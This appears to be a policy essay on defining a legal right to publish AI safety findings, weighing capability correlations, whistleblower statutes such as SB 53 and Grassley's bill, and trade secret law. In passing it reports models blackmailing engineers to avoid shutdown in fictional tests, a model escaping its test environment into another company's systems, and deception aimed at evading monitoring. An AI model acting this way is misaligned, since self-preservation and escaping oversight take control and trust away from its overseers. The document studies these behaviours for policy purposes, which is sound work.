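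Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and picks out the unsafe ones. On the first nine models they tried, the share of harmless records that a model correctly labelled safe correlated with general knowledge at 0.85. On 20 models, the correlation was 0.16. R-Judge's headline score, calculated differently from the same answers, still correlated with general knowledge at 0.76. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would beat five of the 21 models on that headline score.

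The audit also tested whether models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. More capable models tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but the correlation was −0.16 in a larger set of 40, and the difference could be due to chance. *ELBench* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.35 between safety and general capability across nine models, which is weak evidence given how much the audit's correlation varied between sets.

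Wang and colleagues nonetheless found signs of a safety property that general knowledge does not explain. They removed from each ranking the part that knowledge scores predicted, then correlated what was left. A benchmark of whether agents complete harmful tasks still correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so some agreement was to be expected. Still, the result suggests that these tests measure something besides capability, at least when researchers compare many models.

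### Specimen B in numbers

A dispute over a publication right would concern one paper. Suppose that the method in specimen B raises a model's score on a deception test by 8 points and its score on a general capability index by 5. These numbers, and the others in this example, are invented. Suppose also that among the company's earlier models, each extra point of capability normally came with 1.2 extra points on the deception test. The general improvement would then account for 1.2 × 5 = 6 of the 8 points:

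safety gain left over = 8 − (1.2 × 5) = 2

The 2 points are the residual, the part of the safety gain that the rise in capability does not predict. A researcher could offer it as evidence that the method is more than an ordinary performance improvement labeled as safety.

The residual of 2 is weaker evidence than it appears. The figure of 1.2 has to come from a line fitted to past models, because a Spearman correlation measures only how strongly two rankings are related, not how much one score changes with the other. The residual would be 3 if the true figure were 1.0, and 0 if it were 1.6. Models also scatter around the line. If two equally capable models often differ by 3 points on the deception test, a residual of 2 is unremarkable.

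A pattern across models also may not hold for a change within one model. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that, across ten models in ten languages, higher general knowledge went with fewer successful attacks, at a correlation of −0.47. After the researchers removed the average for each model and each language, the correlation was −0.03. A better comparison for specimen B would be to take the same starting model, raise its capability by 5 points through ordinary training and measure how much deception falls. That experiment needs the company's model and computing power, which a researcher in a dispute with the company may not get.

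The choice of tests can matter even more. On some measures, such as sycophancy, more capable models tend to do worse. If each capability point normally lowered safety by 0.6 points, the expected change from a 5-point capability gain would be a 3-point safety loss, and the same 8-point safety gain would leave a residual of 11. The capability index may also be too narrow. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on methods for reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour. It checks for side effects on capability only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, and notes that the methods might harm abilities it did not measure. The methods could just as easily improve those abilities, which would make a residual look larger than it is.

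The subtraction can also remove real safety gains. An agent that stops pretending to have finished its work may then finish it, which would raise its capability score. Some of the 5 points would then come from the drop in deception, and deducting 6 points from the safety gain would penalise the method for reducing deception.

Even a perfectly measured residual would not show whether a paper is safe to publish. Readers of specimen B get the whole method, including both the 8-point safety gain and the 5-point capability gain. A method with a large residual could still give competitors a big jump in performance, and a residual of zero would not stop a method from making models less deceptive. The residual can't be calculated for findings that improve nothing, including specimen A and the flawed safeguard in specimen F. As a legal test, safety effect relative to capability could at most help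 classify papers about methods, and it would work best when the capability gain is close to zero.

### The dispute over human feedback

Under another proposed test, the right would cover a paper if publishing it made the world safer on balance. This test comes closest to what people care about. RLHF is a useful case for checking whether informed people can apply the test, because they have argued about its effects in hindsight.

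Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an online essay written soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He argued that researchers need to build basic solutions before they can study harder alignment problems. He thought RLHF had added little to AI companies' income so far, since training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway. He also argued that safety researchers are a small part of the field, so any capabilities progress they cause by accident should be a small part of the total. He thought that if researchers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated what AI could do and then faced a more abrupt change.

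One critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano said instead that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use, it worked as a conversational assistant, and the public hadn't noticed how much the underlying models had improved.

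The two later found that they disagreed partly about scale. The critic was thinking of total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion in 2023. Christiano was willing to accept $10 billion as a share of that, and guessed that a 2–5% increase might bring human-level AI forward by a week or two. The critic thought the money would do several times more harm than average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building human-level AI.

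Evidence that might have settled the matter was hard to interpret. OpenAI had trained one version of its model on human-approved examples and the next with RLHF, but commenters pointed out that the company might also have changed the training data, so comparing the two versions might not isolate the effect of RLHF. The critic then cited the erratic early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as proof that a product without RLHF was not commercially viable, but this relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

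A different commenter argued that if others would have invented RLHF anyway, the safety work had achieved nothing either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters. His answer is persuasive, but it applies to the harm as much as to the benefit, so both depend on what would have happened without the work.

These were knowledgeable people discussing a published method and a product they could all use. A researcher who had to apply the net-risk test before publishing would know much less. The test's result also depends on beliefs that have little to do with the paper, such as whether faster AI progress is bad in itself. So two adjudicators who agreed about every technical detail could reach opposite decisions, and neither the researcher nor the company could predict the outcome.

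### Publishing research on how models work

Interpretability researchers have had a similar argument about their own field, where the effects are even less direct. A discovery might suggest a better design, inspire someone else's work on capabilities, or give engineers tools that speed up their experiments. Anthropic studied induction heads, small mechanisms that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and two papers on improving capabilities cited that research as a core motivation. But most advances in AI have come from broad ideas and trial and error, without a detailed understanding of what happens inside a model.

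In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts credits the field with many fundamental improvements that came from sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates different parts of a text. He wants more methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement. A more cautious researcher could see these improvements as a reason to keep some results private.

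The cautious camp recommends judging each project separately. It would share foundational discoveries first with a few trusted colleagues, but freely publish tools for detecting a particular behaviour and further examples of a known mechanism. Others would publish nearly everything, because indirect effects are too hard to trace and secrecy would slow a field that safety may depend on. A publication right would be compatible with both policies, since it would remove the company's veto without requiring anyone to publish.

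The more useful a finding is for safety, the more useful it probably is for capabilities, which makes the two harder to separate in a definition. Understanding a model better helps researchers make it both safer and more capable. A test that compared the two effects would therefore give no clear answer for the most important discoveries. Some researchers ask the narrower question of whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities without adding to anyone's understanding of models.

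### What a competitor could build

Under a legal version of that narrower test, the question would be whether a competent competitor could use the paper to build a stronger model than it could have otherwise. This would be more practical than a test of net risk because the evidence is mostly in the paper, and engineers from outside the company could assess it without having to take a view on humanity's future.

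*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic researchers, illustrates the difficulty of telling safety findings from capability findings. It describes how the company trained its Claude models not to misbehave in fictional tests, where earlier versions had, for example, blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples of good conduct in similar situations only reduced misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its values reduced it to about 3%. The most efficient training set, made up of conversations in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, matched the best result from training on situations similar to the tests with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

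To make these results useful, Kutasov and colleagues had to disclose much about how Anthropic trains a commercial product. They describe the six steps in which Claude drafts, reviews and rewrites the training conversations, and report that leaving out the final rewrite raises misbehaviour to 19%. They name the two released models that Anthropic trained on close imitations of the test. They also reveal that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training environments involved chat without tools.

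Anthropic published the post itself, so there was no dispute. If the company had objected, a competitor test would have given an uncertain answer. A rival could use the post mainly to build a better-behaved model, and the post expresses the hope that other developers will do so. But a rival might also adapt the drafting and rewriting procedure to teach skills unrelated to safety. How much that would help depends on what the rival already knows, which outsiders can only estimate. The post also warns that other organisations may get different results, because the methods grew out of Anthropic's own systems.

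The test therefore needs a definition of "stronger". If the word covers any improvement that customers would pay for, the test excludes most useful safety methods, because people prefer products that behave well. If it means only greater general capability, *Teaching Claude Why* probably passes. Specimen B fails under either definition, because anyone who copies its method gains 5 points on the capability index. It might have passed the residual test, so the choice of test could determine whether other developers learn how to reduce deception.

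*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) applies a more detailed version of the competitor question to countries. It sorts safety research by four risks that a country such as the United States or China would take by cooperating with a rival: that cooperation advances AI capabilities everywhere, helps the rival in particular, exposes other sensitive information, or gives the rival an opportunity to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The last risk arises mainly from working together, so it matters less for a published paper. The other three apply well to companies too.

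Bucknall and colleagues judged two areas to be relatively low in risk. One is verification, which means confirming claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. The other is the writing of shared protocols, which mostly put existing knowledge into a standard form. Shared infrastructure is riskier because software and computers built for safety research can often serve capability research too. These judgements cover whole areas, and the researchers note exceptions, such as mathematical verification methods that might reveal unknown properties of a system. A law that protected the low-risk areas would be another list of subjects. It would be more useful for an adjudicator to apply the researchers' questions to each paper.

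Evaluations, the area that includes specimen A, show why. Measuring a model does not improve it, so a test result is unlikely to advance the state of the art directly. But testers use elicitation techniques to draw out a model's best performance, and these techniques can be valuable in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built it into the standing instructions of some products. A precise test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone who wants that ability measure their progress.

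On this analysis, specimen A contains at least the result, the technique that produced it and the test questions. The public learns from the result that the model is dangerous, while a competitor gets almost nothing to build with. The technique might make a competitor's model stronger, but other scientists may also need it to check the result.

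## Defining safety findings by the danger they reveal

Readers of specimen A would learn that the company's model can help someone build a weapon. A definition could cover any finding that reveals a serious enough danger, regardless of the author's motives or the paper's value to competitors. Many whistleblower laws already contain a threshold of this kind, so drafters could borrow wording that courts have interpreted. They would still have to decide how much harm is enough and how likely it has to be.

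### California's catastrophic-risk threshold

California chose a very high threshold. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, forbids frontier developers to punish certain employees, or silence them by contract, for disclosing information to certain officials and colleagues. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows either a violation of SB 53's own transparency rules or "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". The danger must also result from a "catastrophic risk", which has a long definition:

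- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's activities would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage.
- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

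The definition excludes harm from information that people could already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

The legal research institute LawAI, in *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, points out some odd results. A risk of 49 deaths falls below SB 53's threshold, while New York's whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. A model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate events at different times might not qualify, because no single incident would be large enough. A cyberattack that a person directs would not qualify either, however much damage it did.

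The figure of 50 also makes the threshold look more exact than it is, because SB 53 sets no minimum probability. Suppose one finding shows a 1% chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people, and another shows that 40 people will almost certainly die. The expected number of deaths is 10 for the first and about 40 for the second. The law could cover the first finding if a court accepts that a 1% chance is "material", but it could not cover the second.

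The danger clause protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a death after a model escapes control or an injury resulting from a model's theft. LawAI thinks that most employees whose work relates to safety are probably covered, but notes that a court could read the phrase to mean anyone who works on information security, or only the few people assigned to catastrophic risks. The engineers who designed the architecture in specimen D might well not be covered, although they would be the first to notice that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Contractors are not covered either, although frontier developers often hire them to test models. Employees who are not "covered" can still report violations of law under California's general whistleblower statute.

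Under SB 53, a covered employee can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't protect disclosure to journalists, other scientists or the public. The legislature also exempted employees' reports from the state's public records law because they might contain information that could threaten public safety. From January 2027, the Attorney General must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of these reports, containing only anonymised and aggregated information. A researcher could therefore report specimen A as the law intends without any other developer learning of it.

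SB 53 requires a state agency to review the law's definitions of covered models and developers every year. The agency must consider whether people can tell in advance if a definition applies to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Those would also be good questions to ask about a definition of safety findings. The review does not include the law's list of catastrophic events, so that list will stay as it is until the legislature amends it.

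### The proposed federal threshold

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in 2025. The bill would forbid retaliation against current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation." A vulnerability is a lapse in security that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology. A violation is either a breach of federal law or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths and does not list catastrophic events.

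The last clause matters most for research findings, because many of them reveal a danger that breaks no law. But it makes coverage depend on how the company responds. Suppose a team produces specimen A, and the company delays the model's release, repairs the safeguards and informs the government. The danger was real, but the company has arguably responded appropriately, in which case the bill would not cover the finding. A publication right with the same wording would protect a paper only if the company had neglected the danger, even if other developers also needed similar papers about dangers it had handled well.

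Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, recommend deleting the words about failure to respond. They argue that no other federal whistleblower law contains them, that the bill does not define an appropriate response, and that an employer could point to any cosmetic measure as proof of a response. They also say that a worker would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the response was inadequate. This somewhat overstates the burden, since the bill protects anyone who "reasonably believes" that the conduct is a violation. Still, the worker would need good grounds for both beliefs, and a researcher who found a danger may know little about what senior managers did next.

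Gitau and colleagues identify another gap in the bill that affects research. Independent organisations often test a frontier developer's models under a partnership agreement. Their testers have no employment contract with the developer, so the bill would probably not protect them against it. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

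The bill would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, members and committees of Congress, and people inside the company with authority to act, but it does not address publication. Gitau and colleagues would add a clause protecting workers who go public if other channels have failed to act within a reasonable time, or if the workers reasonably believe that the danger is imminent and serious or that reporting would be futile or lead to retaliation or concealment. This clause would bring the bill close to creating a limited right to publish dangerous findings.

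### The bills of 2026

The Senate referred Grassley's bill to a committee the day he introduced it in May 2025, and wtfvote.us' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which tracks the bill, lists no later action. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. In August, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) described the amendment as the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote.

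A broader House draft of the same month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, takes a narrower approach to whistleblowers. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, it would protect employees and contractors who lawfully report a violation of federal AI law. By that description, a danger that breaks no law would not qualify. The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. SB 53's whistleblower chapter applies only to frontier developers, so a court might decide that the draft overrides it. California's safety researchers would then lose their protection for reporting dangers, though they would gain protection for reporting violations of federal AI law.

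Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte developed part of this draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced with four colleagues on 23 July (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Talks on a bipartisan Senate bill had stalled by late September (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In October, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented her own framework for catastrophic AI risks (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

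A bill that Anthropic had drafted and was circulating in Congress that month also used California's numbers. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

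The same threshold appears in a law about reporting a danger to an official and in a proposal about stopping a product. Blocking a model can prevent an entire launch, while a confidential report does the company little harm unless it proves right. One could therefore support a high threshold for blocking models and a much lower one for reports. Publication falls between the two, because it can do lasting commercial damage but leaves the company free to sell its product.

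### How courts read "substantial and specific danger"

The phrase in Grassley's bill comes from the law that protects federal employees, and the leading case on its meaning is *Chambers v. Department of the Interior*. Teresa Chambers, chief of the United States Park Police, told the Washington Post in 2003 that she had too few officers to patrol parks and parkways around Washington, and that accidents had increased on one parkway where two officers often did the work of four. The department fired her. In 2010 the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears most such cases, ruled that the law protected her statements about the danger.

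The court considered the likelihood, timing and nature of the potential harm. It used likelihood and timing to judge whether a danger was specific, and the nature of the harm to judge whether the danger was substantial. A danger that could cause harm only under speculative or improbable conditions would not count, and harm in the near future counts for much more than harm in the distant future.

Chambers's case supports the view of Sayidali and colleagues that this standard does not require a catastrophe. But it was easier than most AI cases would be, because drivers were already having accidents that anyone could count. A finding about an AI model often concerns a harm that would be terrible but has never happened, so the evidence is strong on the nature of the harm and weak on its likelihood and timing.

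Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It used a previously unknown flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Suppose an employee had predicted this. The harm would have been close in time, because it could happen during the next test, and serious, because it involved intruding into another company's computers. Its likelihood would have been harder to establish, since the prediction depended on a flaw that nobody had yet found. Under SB 53, the model's escape would meet the requirement that it evade its developer's control, but the employee would also need reasonable cause to foresee more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

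The table below applies the two texts to the specimen findings. It assumes that the author has a job the texts cover and reports the finding to an official, since neither text protects publication.

| Specimen | SB 53's danger clause | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| A. Model helps with a weapon | Yes, if the help is expert-level, the weapon is of a listed type and the information is not already public | Yes, if the company has not responded appropriately |
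| B. Training method reduces deception | No | No, unless the company leaves a dangerous model untreated |
| C. Model is less safe than a rival's | Only if the gap creates a catastrophic risk | Only if the gap creates a specific danger that the company neglects |
| D. Architecture makes reasoning harder to monitor | Unlikely | Doubtful, because the harm is distant and uncertain |
| E. Product displaces workers | No | Almost certainly not |
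| F. Safeguard has an exploitable flaw | Depends on what the safeguard prevents | Probably, if the danger is serious and the company does not repair the flaw |

Only specimen A has a good chance of qualifying under both texts, and even that depends on facts the paper might not contain. Specimen C might qualify another way in California, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee whose results contradict the company's public claims could report the contradiction as a violation. LawAI describes this as the first protection for employees who correct what companies say about their safety frameworks, though it covers only corrections made in a report to the authorities.

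### Reasonable belief

Under both texts, the legal test is reasonable belief, which protects a researcher who had good grounds for a concern even if it proves wrong. For federal employees, the test is whether a disinterested observer could reasonably reach the same conclusion from the essential facts that the employee knew or could readily have found out.

A reasonable-belief standard makes a danger threshold easier to apply. If two experts reasonably disagree about whether a model could help a terrorist, an adjudicator does not have to decide who is right. The standard also takes into account facts that the employee could readily have found out. This demands more of a researcher than of most workers, because a researcher can often run another experiment. A researcher who claims that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen might lose protection for not checking whether the same instructions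 are in a textbook.

Under SB 53, an employee of a large developer can use the company's anonymous internal channel based on a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation covers only employees who have reasonable cause for their belief. LawAI notes that an employee could therefore use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and have no claim under that ban if the company retaliated.

A mistaken finding does limited harm when a researcher reports it to an official, who can investigate it and close the file. Publishing it can frighten customers and damage a company before anyone corrects it. Legislators could therefore set a stricter standard for publication, such as requiring researchers to share their data and state their uncertainty. This would protect fewer false alarms but also discourage researchers who have only early evidence of a real danger.

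### Findings reported as part of the job

Whistleblower law developed around people who come across wrongdoing and step outside their normal role to report it. Companies pay safety researchers to look for problems, and the researchers usually report what they find in a memo to their manager. Lawyers call reports made as part of normal duties "duty speech", and US courts have sometimes refused to protect them. In *Willis v. Department of Agriculture* (1998), the Federal Circuit held that a government conservationist who had found farms out of compliance with their conservation plans had only been doing his job.

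Congress partly reversed this for federal employees in the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012. The act covered disclosures made as part of an employee's job, but required the employee to prove that a manager had retaliated against them for the disclosure. In 2017, Congress limited this extra burden to people whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. A bill that Grassley introduced in March 2026 would explicitly protect disclosures made in the normal course of duty, according to congress.wiki (2026), but it too concerns federal employees.

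California's general whistleblower statute protects reports of illegality "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". The danger clause in SB 53 lacks these words. A company's lawyers could argue that the legislature knew how to protect reports made as part of the job and chose not to. The employee's lawyers would have a strong counterargument that the clause covers only people responsible for managing risk, so excluding reports they make as part of their jobs would leave it with almost nothing to protect. Grassley's AI bill does not address the issue either.

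Excluding speech made as part of someone's job would be a bigger problem for a publication right than for whistleblower law, because almost every research paper from a frontier developer is written as part of someone's job. A right with that exclusion would cover an accountant who happened to read about a dangerous test result, but not the scientist who ran the test. Drafters who borrow from whistleblower law would need to add wording like California's, which protects disclosures even when making them is part of the employee's job.

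### Laws that protect going public

The US law for federal employees protects disclosures to anyone, including the public, unless a statute specifically prohibits them or the information is classified. Chambers, for example, spoke to a newspaper. Gitau and colleagues' claim that it would be unprecedented in the US to let employees disclose directly to the public is therefore too strong. But the law does not cover the staff of frontier developers.

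The European Union protects some public disclosures by private-sector employees. Article 87 of its AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and this protection took effect in August 2026. Under Article 15 of the directive, a person who has reported to the authorities, with or without reporting internally first, can go public if nobody takes appropriate action in time, usually three months. A person can also go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authorities would lead to retaliation or have little prospect of success. The directive also covers contractors, trainees and former staff.

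These conditions resemble the clause Gitau and colleagues propose, but the European protection covers only breaches of law, including acts that defeat the purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company would probably breach the Act if it suppressed specimen A and released the model unchanged, but probably not if it dealt with the danger and only refused to let its scientists publish.

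The nearest existing model for suppressed research is section 110 of the US act of 2012, which Congress passed after complaints that officials had altered or held back government scientists' work. It defines censorship as "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". A federal employee can disclose evidence of censorship if they reasonably believe the censorship is causing or will cause a violation of law, gross mismanagement, a gross waste of funds, an abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

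This provision requires that suppressing the research create a danger, so the result itself need not be alarming. Specimen D describes no present harm, but suppressing it would create a danger if other developers adopted the same architecture because nobody had warned them. Specimen F is similar, since other companies may be relying on the flawed safeguard. Even a reassuring or negative result could qualify if hiding it led people to trust something unsafe.

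The provision protects the person who reveals the censorship, though, and gives no explicit right to publish the research. An employee might show, without releasing the whole paper, that a manager deleted its conclusions, although the deleted text may be the best evidence. The provision would also need rewriting to cover private companies. Suppressing government research can be an abuse of authority because that research is supposed to serve the public, but a company usually has the right to keep its results secret. Only the parts about illegality and danger would carry over easily.

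### What a danger threshold leaves out

Most safety research does not reveal a danger, and a null result, meaning a test that finds no effect, would rarely meet the threshold. Suppose researchers test 20 harmless models for a tendency to sabotage their users' work, and the test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. On average, one model will appear dangerous. The researchers could reasonably believe that result, so the right would cover it, but the company could withhold the other 19. Outsiders need all 20 results to see that the alarm is probably false.

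A definition based on danger would exclude good news about a company's models, but the company will often be glad to publish that anyway. It has less reason to publish a null result about one of its safeguards. If a monitoring tool fails to catch deception in a careful trial, the paper may not show that any particular model is dangerous, but other developers that use the tool would want to know.

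Methods such as specimen B, or a better technique for detecting deception, also fall below the threshold. So does evidence that a safeguard works, which other companies could use to protect their customers. A developer may want to keep such results secret because they are useful, and a right based on danger would allow that while letting researchers announce problems.

The threshold also works badly for early signs that mean little separately. Suppose that staff put the chance that a model can evade its monitoring at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. Three teams then each notice an oddity that is five times as likely if the model can evade monitoring as if it cannot. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the three observations are independent. Each one multiplies the odds by five:

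1:99 → 5:99 → 25:99 → 125:99

As the three teams' results are combined, the chance of danger rises from 1% to about 5%, then 20%, then 56%. A team that knows only its own result has evidence of a 5% chance, which a court might well call speculative. If the law protects only findings that pass the threshold on their own, none of the teams can safely publish, and nobody outside the company can combine the results. The company could combine them only if someone there has access to all three and examines them together.

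SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident has a similar gap. It covers a model deceiving its developer to defeat monitoring in a way that increases catastrophic risk, but excludes deception during an evaluation designed to provoke it. The exclusion makes sense for incident reports, because otherwise companies would have to report their own successful tests. But the same exclusion in a definition of safety findings would leave out much of the research on deception, since scientists usually study it by setting up situations that provoke it.

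### The case for a high threshold

Almost everyone accepts the reason for a high threshold. People who disagree about whether bias or job losses belong to AI safety can agree that companies should not use contracts to hide a threat to dozens of lives. A right limited to such threats would also affect very few papers, so a company would have less reason to keep sensitive results from its safety staff.

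Relabelling would also be harder, because a rule like California's would require a plausible route from the finding to a particular kind of disaster. Officials could give each case more attention. LawAI, which criticises SB 53's threshold, also says the state agencies need specialised expertise to evaluate reports, and a lower threshold would give them more to evaluate. It also sees some benefit in protecting only employees who work on these risks, because their reports are likely to be better informed.

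These arguments are weaker on predictability. LawAI worries that researchers will stay silent because they cannot tell whether a new and uncertain risk would reach the required number of deaths. The federal wording sets no such number, but researchers would still have to guess how a court would weigh likelihood against severity. A short list of specified test results, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, would be easier to follow than either, though it would soon need updating.

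A high threshold also suits confidential reports better than publication. The findings that most clearly meet it, such as a detailed account of how a model helps with a weapon, are among the most dangerous to publish in full. An official can read such an account without anyone else learning the method. Null results, monitoring techniques and evidence about safeguards would usually be much safer to publish, but they fall below the threshold.

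## Safety findings that are also trade secrets or product results

Null results and monitoring techniques may be fairly safe to publish, but competitors could profit from many of them. A company that has paid for months of such research can often claim the result as a trade secret, even when everyone agrees that it concerns safety. Because the same result can be both a safety finding and a trade secret, a definition of protected disclosures has to specify whether the researcher's claim or the company's prevails.

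### What the law counts as a trade secret

The first requirement for a trade secret in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021) is that it be "financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information", in any form. Almost any research finding meets that requirement.

The owner must also have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret. The *Uniform Trade Secrets Act with 1985 Amendments* (1985), a model law from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws that most states have adopted, gives examples in its official comments, including telling employees that a secret exists, limiting access to those who need it and controlling entry to the plant. A frontier developer with confidentiality agreements and restricted access to its research would normally meet this requirement.

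Finally, the information must have "independent economic value, actual or potential", because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Information known throughout an industry does not qualify, even if the general public does not know it. The comments on the model law give the example of a method of casting metal that is well known in the foundry industry. Similarly, if every frontier developer knows that a certain training shortcut encourages deception, none of them can claim that knowledge as a trade secret. But if several developers independently discovered the same flaw and hid it from one another, they could all have a valid claim.

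Proper means include independent research and reverse engineering, which is working backwards from a product to find out how its maker built it. A fault that anyone can find by questioning a public chatbot for an afternoon is therefore unlikely to be a trade secret, but one that appears only in training records or in the model's internal activity could well be.

Negative results can also be trade secrets. According to the comments, the results of long and expensive research can qualify even if they show only that a process will not work, because a competitor could save the cost of finding out. If a safety team spends six months learning that a monitoring tool misses most deception, that result could qualify because it would spare other developers the same work, which is also a reason to publish it.

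A finding can still be a trade secret if a researcher leaves the files behind and writes it down from memory. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, explains that facts an employee memorised at work can be trade secrets if they meet the usual conditions.

A company could block specimens B and D and many null results if trade secrets always took priority, as they would in ordinary cases under the 2024 open letter. But if safety always took priority, specimen D's author could publish the design of the company's next model to explain one drawback.

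### The immunity for confidential disclosure

US law already puts safety reports ahead of trade secrets in one small area. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives whistleblowers immunity under federal and state trade secret law when they go to an official, a lawyer or a court. Those who go to an official or a lawyer must do so in confidence and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

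The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers must mention it in their confidentiality agreements, or they cannot recover punitive damages or legal fees from employees they did not notify.

The immunity does not cover publication. A published paper is not a disclosure in confidence, and its purpose is to inform other scientists, so even if it also exposed a crime, it would not meet the requirement that a disclosure be made "solely" to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Most safety findings do not involve a suspected violation. The immunity also applies only to trade secret law, so a company could still claim that the researcher broke a contract.

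Even people who stay within the immunity's limits may have to argue for it in court. Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act* describes a 2018 case in which a dismissed manager had shown her former employer's secrets to her own lawyer, under a court order. That was the first time a court granted the immunity, two years after Congress created it. The Resnick Law Group's *Federal Trade Secrets Law Grants Immunity to Employees Who Act as Whistleblowers* describes another case, in which a defendant said he had given documents to his lawyer to investigate wrongdoing. The court refused to dismiss the claim against him at the outset because he had not yet presented any evidence.

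A researcher who publishes a trade secret without consent, knowing of a duty to keep it secret, commits misappropriation. The owner can sue for damages or seek an injunction. The crime of trade secret theft is narrower. The person must intend to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and must intend or know that the owner will be injured. A scientist who posts a warning publicly may not meet these requirements, although a prosecutor could argue that competitors were bound to benefit.

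Trade secret law sometimes makes exceptions when enforcement would be dangerous. Under the model law, a court can in exceptional circumstances let someone keep using a misappropriated secret in exchange for a royalty. The comments cite a 1967 New York case about a weapons control system for military aircraft, in which the court considered that stopping the supplier from using the secret would have endangered American personnel in Vietnam. But that remedy depends on one identifiable user who can pay. After publication, anyone can use the secret, and the owner may never learn who has.

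### Four commercial objections

A company can object to a safety paper on commercial grounds without having a trade secret to protect. The paper might reveal a method or a product plan, embarrass the company, or compare it unfavorably with a rival.

The most serious objection is usually that a disclosure would reveal a company's methods. A competitor that reads how a company trains its models can copy the technique, and a court cannot undo what the competitor has learned. Specimens B and D both raise this problem. A product plan, such as a model's release date or a feature that customers have not seen, is also valuable to competitors, but it loses most of its value when the product goes on sale. The author can often leave the plan out or wait for the launch without losing the finding.

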